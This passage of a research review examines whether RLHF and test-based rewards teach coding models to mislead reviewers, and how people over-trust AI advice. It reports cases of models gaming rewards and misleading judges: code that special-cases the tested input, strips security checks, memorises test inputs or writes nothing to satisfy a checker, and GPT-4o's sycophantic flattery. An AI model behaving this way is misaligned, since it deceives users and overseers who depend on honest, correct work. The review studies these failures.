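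A comparison with a better reward supports the view that the imperfect reward caused the rise in false acceptance. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the APPS tests, correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less. Raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This comparison used 160 of the original 250 problems in each task.

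The question-answering results are much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found two serious problems. The reward models were never given the passage the question was about, so they couldn't check whether an answer was true. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which, by another AI model's assessment, was too little to settle the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. Under those conditions, the model could learn to argue persuasively but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

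Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot votes, but with full passages, a newer model and a requirement to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the improvement in accuracy, but their absence may not be the only reason for the original result.

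The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply in which the original researchers argue that shortened inputs are common in training and that real raters can't check long documents either. They are right that raters often judge without enough information. But withholding the passage from the model as well removes its chance to earn approval by answering correctly, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

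The programming task had a milder version of the problem: the set-up cut off about 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the programming effect. They did not repeat the human ratings, so the programming result is still suggestive evidence from ten people.

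### More convincing without being more correct

Other work also finds that approval can rise without a matching improvement in accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48 percent increase. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. These figures describe the answers and their ratings, so they don't show whether people became worse at finding false claims.

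Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the agreeableness in check. The problem was flattery and agreement rather than hidden errors, but the case shows that adding users' approval to training can have effects the developer doesn't want.

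The clearest measurements come from experiments in which an AI model acts as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had no solution to compare the answers with when it judged them. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted its wrong answers more often, so the training had not simply exploited a quirk of one judge. When the reward depended on the true answer instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

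Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from working through the problems in writing. The reason this matters is clear from a formula that holds for human judges too:

approval − correctness = (share wrong × false acceptance rate) − (share correct × share of correct outputs rejected)

The gap between approval and correctness cannot exceed the share of wrong outputs. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, the gap is at most 5 points, even if the judge accepts every error. Capable models may therefore show only a small gap while their remaining errors are very hard to spot. In one of Zhou's tests, the model could write out its reasoning and started with 84 percent accuracy. After training, the gap was only 9 points, but the judge accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers.

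Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also trained a model on the combined verdicts of several AI judges. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Using several judges helps less when they share a weakness, and the same may be true of human raters who all test ordinary inputs.

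These experiments show that training can teach a model to exploit a judge who can't check the answer, but the judges were AI models, and people may not respond the same way. A direct experiment for code would be to train one copy of a model on human ratings and another on thorough tests, then have reviewers examine code with equally serious faults from each. If reviewers missed faults more often in code from the copy trained on ratings, training on human approval would be a more likely cause than the difficulty of the problems.

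### Do automatic tests solve the problem?

Developers can avoid raters' shortcuts by running each program and rewarding it for passing tests, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Neat layout and a confident explanation can't earn the reward, because the program has to produce the expected results. But the tests cover a limited set of inputs, and a faulty program that passes them earns the full reward every time. Unlike a rater's occasional slip, this error doesn't average out over many attempts.

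Training on weak tests doesn't always make a model noticeably worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks, using either about 3 tests per task or about 105. With the smaller set, the model often earned rewards for programs that failed the larger one. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases and found that about 48 percent had real bugs, while the rest reflected quirks of the tests. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher.

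The number of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model had produced the same kinds of wrong output before training began. This suggests that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching the model new ways to pass. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and only 400 training steps, so the result may not apply to the systems developers now use for large projects. The study also didn't ask people to look for the bugs.

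Larger coding tasks give a model more ways to pass without solving the problem. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 AI-written fixes that developers had used as training examples because the fixes passed their tests. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference solution on an input mentioned in the problem description. An AI reviewer judged many of these differences harmless but classed 6.9 percent of all the fixes as wrong. One fix made an exception for the exact item the test checked, and another removed security checks from a login-related service. No person confirmed these classifications, though two further AI reviews gave broadly similar results.

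Better models can also expose weaknesses in tests that seemed adequate. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan asked AI models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 percent with the same tests.

The Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, found in *The Verification Horizon* that a model could keep passing tests during training while relying more and more on shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The team therefore added a monitor that reviewed the model's actions and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. Across three sets of tasks, the share of solutions that passed the tests using a shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The team used the same monitor to identify shortcuts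 in these results, so the figures would miss any it failed to recognise.

The Qwen Team also trained models on the reactions of software engineers who used its coding assistant at work. Accepting a result and moving on to another request could count as approval. The training raised scores on the team's internal tests, by 13.3 points on one of them. But an engineer who hasn't noticed a bug also moves on, so this feedback can reward hidden errors just as a hurried rater does.

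A model can also work towards visible tests after training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects with tests they could run as often as they liked. These visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked combinations that the instructions also required. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two results, but none eliminated them, and the largest gaps grew with the size of the project. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that had merely memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents trying and failing to make the parts work together.

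Human reviewers can catch some problems that automatic tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written pull requests that pass the automatic tests. The estimate is adjusted for how strict the reviewers were, since they accepted only 68 percent of a comparison set of human-written changes that had all previously been merged. Some of the rejected AI changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were correct but poorly written. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, which human programmers can normally do.

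Adding more automatic checks can create new gaps. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that earned a reward whenever a security checker found no fault. The model learned that it could always earn the reward by writing no code. Only 15 of the 124 studies in the review measured whether improving one quality, such as security or speed, had made another worse.

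## When do people accept a machine's answer in place of their own judgement?

People can accept an answer without examining it because it came from a system they think is usually right. The harmful form of this habit is called automation bias, and psychologists began measuring it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In those experiments, and in newer ones with chatbots, people often follow wrong advice even when they have what they need to reject it. But imperfect advice can raise their overall accuracy, so following a machine is not in itself a mistake.

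### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Both errors can happen with the number-comparing function. Suppose a programmer has a correct version, which tells entries apart by their position in the list, and an AI tool recommends comparing their values instead. If the programmer makes the change and keeps it even though the test on [1.0, 1.0] now fails, that is an error of commission. If an automatic checker scans the faulty version and warns only about a missing comment, a reviewer who adds the comment and looks no further makes an error of omission.

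Neither error depends on how the code looks. Chatbot answers usually come with a fluent explanation, so it is hard to tell whether people accept them because they trust the source or because the writing is good. The early cockpit experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the source, because the aids in them gave only short prompts.

### Eighty students at a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each spent a little over an hour on a simple flight simulation. Keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

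Half of the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that it could fail in both ways, and had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who checked could therefore have avoided every error. The table shows how many events the average student got right:

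| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column.)

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. But the aid helped so much with the other 88 events that students who had it did better overall.

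The students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Those who followed more wrong instructions tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.66). In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka suggests several reasons: people like to save effort, they try less hard when they share a task, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. A questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards can't show which of these mattered most.

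Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which a warning system gave a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Evidently, people can know and sincerely recommend the right checking procedure without following it.

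Skitka's group also tested some remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulation alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Only the lesson about the two kinds of error made a detectable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. But the students who received the lesson missed just as many unannounced events. Working with a partner, being ordered to check and seeing the word "Verify" did not reliably reduce either kind of error.

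### Where attention goes

The lesson may have helped with wrong instructions because an instruction gives people a cue to check. When an aid fails to report an event, there is no cue, so a student could catch the omission only by watching the gauges and map throughout.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and explains both mainly through attention. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. A person may not look at the gauges at all, or may look without noticing that they contradict the advice.

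Automation bias therefore depends partly on how people divide limited attention. It is sensible for a busy person to watch a reliable system less closely than an unreliable one. This becomes complacency when the person checks less than the system's record and the consequences of an error would justify. In Skitka's experiment, though, students with the aid tracked the moving target no better than the others, so any attention they saved on the gauges didn't visibly improve their main task.

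Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people relied less on an automated aid, and made fewer errors of commission, when they had to account for their accuracy. Code reviewers also divide their attention and answer to colleagues, but we would need workplace data to know whether they become complacent about AI-written changes.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how readily people accept a chatbot's answers, using three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Shaw and Nave registered their predictions in advance. They introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

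Participants worked on seven puzzles that, like the bat-and-ball problem, each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. They could ask it anything, reject its answers or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Which puzzles got the wrong answer was decided at random.

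In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were ones that people are drawn to anyway, and people working without it got only 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 31.5 percent, which is 14.3 points lower. But people had opened the chat on only 52.8 percent of those puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, when they used it. So out of every 80 times that people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, they would have got about 53 wrong without it.

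Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 percent of the time) as without it (74.6 percent).

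People under time pressure who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one, however. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer still solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, but those under time pressure did so only 6.2 percent of the time. More of them rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain some of this. The time limit seems to have made people less able to find a better answer, but not much more inclined to accept the chatbot's.

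In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they were not simply rejecting more of the chatbot's advice regardless of whether it was right.

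The accuracy figures are less encouraging:

| Group | Accuracy without the chatbot | When the chatbot was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback raised accuracy in every column. But when the chatbot gave wrong advice, the rewarded group's accuracy was 18.7 points lower than without the chatbot, while the control group's was 11.7 points lower. The rewarded participants were better at the puzzles, so they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. The exact gaps are uncertain because each participant in this experiment did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

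The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Money may make people try harder, while feedback also shows them that the chatbot is often wrong. Programmers rarely get feedback this quickly, since a bug may take months to appear or never be noticed.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but in the first experiment it was unclear whether this was because they rejected its advice more often. Shaw and Nave only measured these traits, so making someone trust AI less might not make them less likely to follow wrong advice.

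### How accurate does the AI need to be?

The first experiment's figures also show when access to the chatbot helps on average. If the AI is right on a share *p* of puzzles, expected accuracy with access to it is:

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

Access helps when this exceeds 45.8, the accuracy of people working alone. Compared with working alone, people gain 25.2 points when the AI is right and lose 14.3 when it is wrong, so the break-even point is:

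*p* = 14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.362

The rounded figures in Shaw and Nave's summary are a gain of 25 points when the AI was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong. On those figures, access to the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, so an AI that was wrong more often than right could still have improved it. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, which works out at an average accuracy of 51.3 percent with access, compared with 45.8 percent without it.

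The break-even point depends heavily on how well people do alone. In the third experiment, it was about 31 percent for the control group and 53 percent for the group with money and feedback. The same calculation for Skitka's flight simulation gives about 80 percent, because students without the aid handled nearly all the events on which it failed. The aid was right on 88 percent of events, so it helped, but one that was right on 75 percent would probably have done harm.

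These calculations assume that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way as a less accurate one. In practice, they would probably consult a reliable AI more often and check it less. The effect also depends on which mistakes the AI makes. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that many people would have given anyway. An AI that made mistakes people are less likely to make themselves could lead more of them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

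### When the average is the wrong guide

Average accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 puzzles and people respond to it as they did in the first experiment. With access to the AI, they get about 239 more of those 950 puzzles right, but on the other 50 their correct answers fall from about 23 to 16. Access to the AI is very beneficial overall if all the puzzles matter equally, but harmful if each of the seven extra mistakes is more than about 33 times as bad as each mistake avoided.

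The break-even point rises from 36 to 85 percent if the mistakes that wrong advice causes are ten times as harmful as those that right advice prevents, and to 98 percent if they are a hundred times as harmful.

Some software errors can do far more harm than others. An AI tool may write hundreds of routine functions well and then omit a check on who may see a customer's records. Teams have reviewers partly to catch such omissions, so how often reviewers accept faulty code matters more here than their average accuracy.

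A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but people may also check its answers less. In the example, people with access to the AI fail to correct about 34 of its 50 wrong answers. If the AI improved to 990 correct answers in 1,000 and people stopped checking altogether, all ten of its errors would get through, which is still fewer than 34. Most teams would welcome this change unless one of the ten errors could do serious damage and a careful person would have caught it.

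In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong recommendations from a decision-support system significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at working without it. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which raised the concern that doctors lose some diagnostic skill after working with AI. If that happens, a person's accuracy without AI can fall over time, and a comparison made today could understate the eventual harm of relying on it.

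### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who get a doubtful answer from an AI can follow it, reject it or admit that they can't tell. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI affects whether people admit this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

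In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The effect didn't depend on people choosing to ask for help. When the advice appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, they declined 1 percent, compared with 35 percent without AI.

Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged if they declined. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that repeated the rules before each question, the results were:

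| With money at stake | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| Could consult AI | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6 cents |

The money did lead people to consult the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), and it raised the accuracy of those who had access to the AI from 11 to 16 percent. Their accuracy was still well below that of the group without AI.

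Among participants with no money at stake, 27.5 percent of responses were correct without AI and only 9.2 percent with it, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had little reason to expect that. Chatbots answer many film questions correctly, and someone who thinks an AI is more likely than not to be right should answer, even with money at stake. The experiments show how badly a mistaken belief about an AI can mislead people, but they don't establish that participants were careless. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI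 is usually right.

In code review, "I can't tell whether this handles repeated numbers" can be the most useful comment a reviewer writes, because it gives the author a reason to add a test. A reviewer who feels confident because of an AI tool's answer may never write that comment.

### Is cognitive surrender more than automation bias?

Shaw and Nave think their results call for a new theory. They add a System 3, the reasoning that AI carries out outside the brain, to the fast System 1 and the deliberate System 2. They describe cognitive surrender as a broad tendency to depend on AI and stop deliberating, whereas automation bias refers to specific errors that people make with automated tools. They also distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a task but keep control of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026),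 Nave uses a calculator as an example of offloading. In surrender, he says, people adopt the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed over the decision.

The experiments don't measure this difference directly. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted giving its answer as surrender (73.2 percent of cases) and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7 percent). By this rule, someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering. The rule also doesn't measure whether people realised how much they were relying on the chatbot, though they knew they had asked for help because they had chosen to open the chat. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications for their answers, so measuring the length of justifications would be a more direct test.

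Shaw and Nave suggest that feedback can help distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right". Learning about the AI's errors should weaken the rule. In the third experiment, people who received money and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often, as expected if they were relying on the rule of thumb. They still followed the wrong advice 57.7 percent of the time, but some would have given the same tempting answer without the chatbot. The result is therefore consistent with surrender but is not strong evidence for it.

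A further objection is that people consulted doctors, colleagues and reference books long before AI, and psychologists have not needed a separate system of thought for each. Shaw replies, in the Wharton Executive Education article, that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available, whereas AI will answer almost anything at any time. Human advice also tends to come with signs of doubt that prompt people to question it. These differences are real, but the experiments compared having a chatbot with having no help, so they can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person who gave the same answers. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. That suggests people defer to AI to an unusual degree, although the figure comes from research on other tasks.

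Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept that AI changes how people think, but argue in *Before You Think* that Tri-System Theory faces significant challenges as it stands. They prefer the term System 0, which places AI's influence before a person's own thinking begins. This may suit some cases of code review better. For example, a reviewer who first reads an AI-written summary of a pull request may examine the code carefully but look only at the parts the summary mentions.

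The term "cognitive surrender" has spread beyond reasoning puzzles. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, applies it to programmers who accept an AI tool's output because they feel there is nothing left to check. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, apply it to students who use an online mathematics platform. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. Response times didn't show this change in supervised tests, where students couldn't readily use AI. In supervised tests of retention, the odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems.

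Rismanchian and colleagues make a good case that students used AI and learned less. But their data can't show whether students read the AI's answers critically before submitting them, and a student can learn little even when the AI's answer is correct. Learning little from a correct answer is quite different from following wrong advice in a cockpit, and using one term for both may obscure the difference.

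The concept of surrender to AI does cover cases that measures of automation bias miss. A programmer who accepts correct AI-written code without reading it makes no error of commission or omission, but has not used their own judgement and would have accepted faulty code just as readily. To find out whether AI makes this more common, researchers could give people identical answers from a chatbot, a named human expert and a printed answer key, and record how much they check each one before accepting it. If people checked the chatbot's answers least, even when they believed all three sources were equally reliable, that would be a reason to treat surrender to AI as something new.

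## Are AI-written changes reviewed less carefully at work?

In experiments, reviewers look at code labeled as AI-written for slightly longer than other code, or treat it the same. Evidence from workplaces is less reassuring. At one company that researchers followed for more than two years, the number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers, and people left many more changes unread or approved them without comment. These studies all measure how much effort people put into review, not how many faults they miss, so they are only a rough guide to how well review works.

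### The same code with and without an AI label

Real AI-written changes differ from human-written ones in size, style and purpose, so people may review them differently for reasons other than who wrote them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing all reviewers the same code and varying only what they are told about its author.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, and the researchers then planted faults in it. In two of the files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two segments to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same segments without the comment.

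People looked at the labelled segments for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line segment that took about 15 seconds to read, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, to a 25-line segment. It made no meaningful difference to very short segments. The estimates for single segments are rough because people read at very different speeds.

The eye tracker also measured how far people's eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. The label had no detectable effect on jump length, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

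This conclusion assumes that the length of a jump measures thoroughness. But someone who reads a function line by line, then rereads it while thinking about repeated values, makes jumps of about the same length both times. The extra seconds could therefore have gone into useful checking. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more faults. Alternatively, people may have spent the time comparing the code with the prompt, or the highlighting may have drawn their attention. The researchers didn't record which planted faults people found, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. They had also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

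In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 said they had looked for different problems. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A label might therefore do harm even if it makes a reviewer who trusts AI pay more attention, because the extra time goes into checking style and consistency, which reveal little about whether the code is correct. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change.

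Fourteen participants also used the prompt. Seven treated it as documentation, five as a requirement the code had to meet, and two as both. Comparing code with a prompt is a sensible way to check whether the tool did what the programmer asked, but it would miss the fault in the number-comparing function, because a typical prompt for that function wouldn't mention repeated values.

### A job title matters more than an AI label

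A much larger experiment detected no effect of an AI label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Jenna Butler and colleagues asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four code snippets each. The researchers randomly varied whether each snippet was labeled as generated with AI help or written without AI, and whether its author was listed as a Level 1 Engineer or a Principal Engineer.

Engineers rated authors who had used AI 0.03 standard deviations less competent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A senior title raised ratings of the author's competence by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.15, although the code was the same. These effects are small. Even the larger one would move an average author only to about the 57th percentile. The title helped about as much whether or not the author had used AI, so a senior engineer's reputation may also raise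 ratings of code that an AI tool largely wrote.

Engineers thought better of the senior authors' code, but the title didn't change how many comments they left. By that rough measure, they looked no less hard for things to criticise. Three of the four snippets contained a total of eight planted bugs, but the researchers analysed ratings and numbers of comments, not which bugs people found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

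Some engineers may have overlooked the sentence about AI, but at least some noticed it. The engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written remarks on snippets whose authors had used it, compared with 7 of 236 remarks on the other snippets.

Butler's team set out to test several earlier studies that had found a penalty for using AI. In a brain-imaging study published in 2020, Huang and colleagues found that software engineers rejected changes more often when a label attributed the changes to a machine. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on tasks from data analysis to creative writing, and found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated authors who used AI as 9 percent less competent, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations.

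Familiarity with AI could explain much of the disagreement. In the Chinese study, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8 percent of participants used AI to write code. If the penalty depended only on whether the reviewer used AI, the expected penalty there would be:

(0.978 × 0.02) + (0.022 × 0.46) ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

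That is close to the experiment's result. The match may be partly luck, since Huang and colleagues presented the machine as working alone, while people at Microsoft used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result. The tasks also differed.

The effect of seniority may be more persistent. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers had 62 percent lower odds of strong resistance from reviewers than junior engineers. Some of that difference may arise because senior engineers write better code. To estimate how much comes from bias, Butler's team converted the Google figure to standard deviations:

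ln(0.38) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.53

The effect of the title in the experiment, 0.18, is about a third of this. The comparison is rough because resistance to a change and ratings of its author are different measures. Reviewers may also be unaware of how much they attend to the author. In another study the paper cites, an eye tracker showed that every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2 percent said they had.

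### Did review become less careful because of AI?

Reviewers' habits at work can shift over months in ways that a single experiment wouldn't reveal. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 software projects before and after they adopted AI agents, tools that can write and submit whole changes themselves. If agents make people complacent, so that they monitor the automated work too little, reviews should become less careful after adoption.

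Reviews did become faster, less detailed and more permissive. But they changed in much the same way among 228 developers in projects where no agents were active. Awan used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one change from the other:

effect of agents = (change among developers who adopted agents) − (change among developers in projects without agents)

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers who adopt agents go from writing 2.0 comments per review to 1.5, while other developers go from 1.8 to 1.3. Both averages fall by 0.5, so the estimated effect of agents is zero. A researcher who studied only the adopters would have attributed the whole decline to agents.

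Developers in the comparison group, whose projects did not use agents, may still have used AI in ways that leave no trace, for instance by asking a chatbot for a function and pasting it in. If so, AI may have contributed to the general trend, and subtracting that trend would hide part of its effect. Developers who adopted agents did not become less careful in every respect. They put in as much coding effort as before, tested slightly better, and submitted changes with descriptions that were 76.8 percent longer.

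*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came to a more worrying conclusion. It compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. The rest were not all rejections, since many reviews consist only of comments. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

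A general loosening of standards doesn't explain this, because approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent of reviews in January to 29.1 percent in June. The size of the agents' changes doesn't explain it either, since it stayed nearly the same. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers with a growing workload got used to approving agents' changes by reflex. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

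That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to write, so approvals and comments would move in opposite directions even if everyone checked as carefully as before. The companies behind the agents also updated them during 2025. Approving more of the code would have been reasonable if it had improved, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

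Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Awan tested whether developers review differently in general after adopting agents, while Yu and colleagues tested whether people become more lenient towards agents' changes in particular as they see more of them.

### Who counts as a reviewer?

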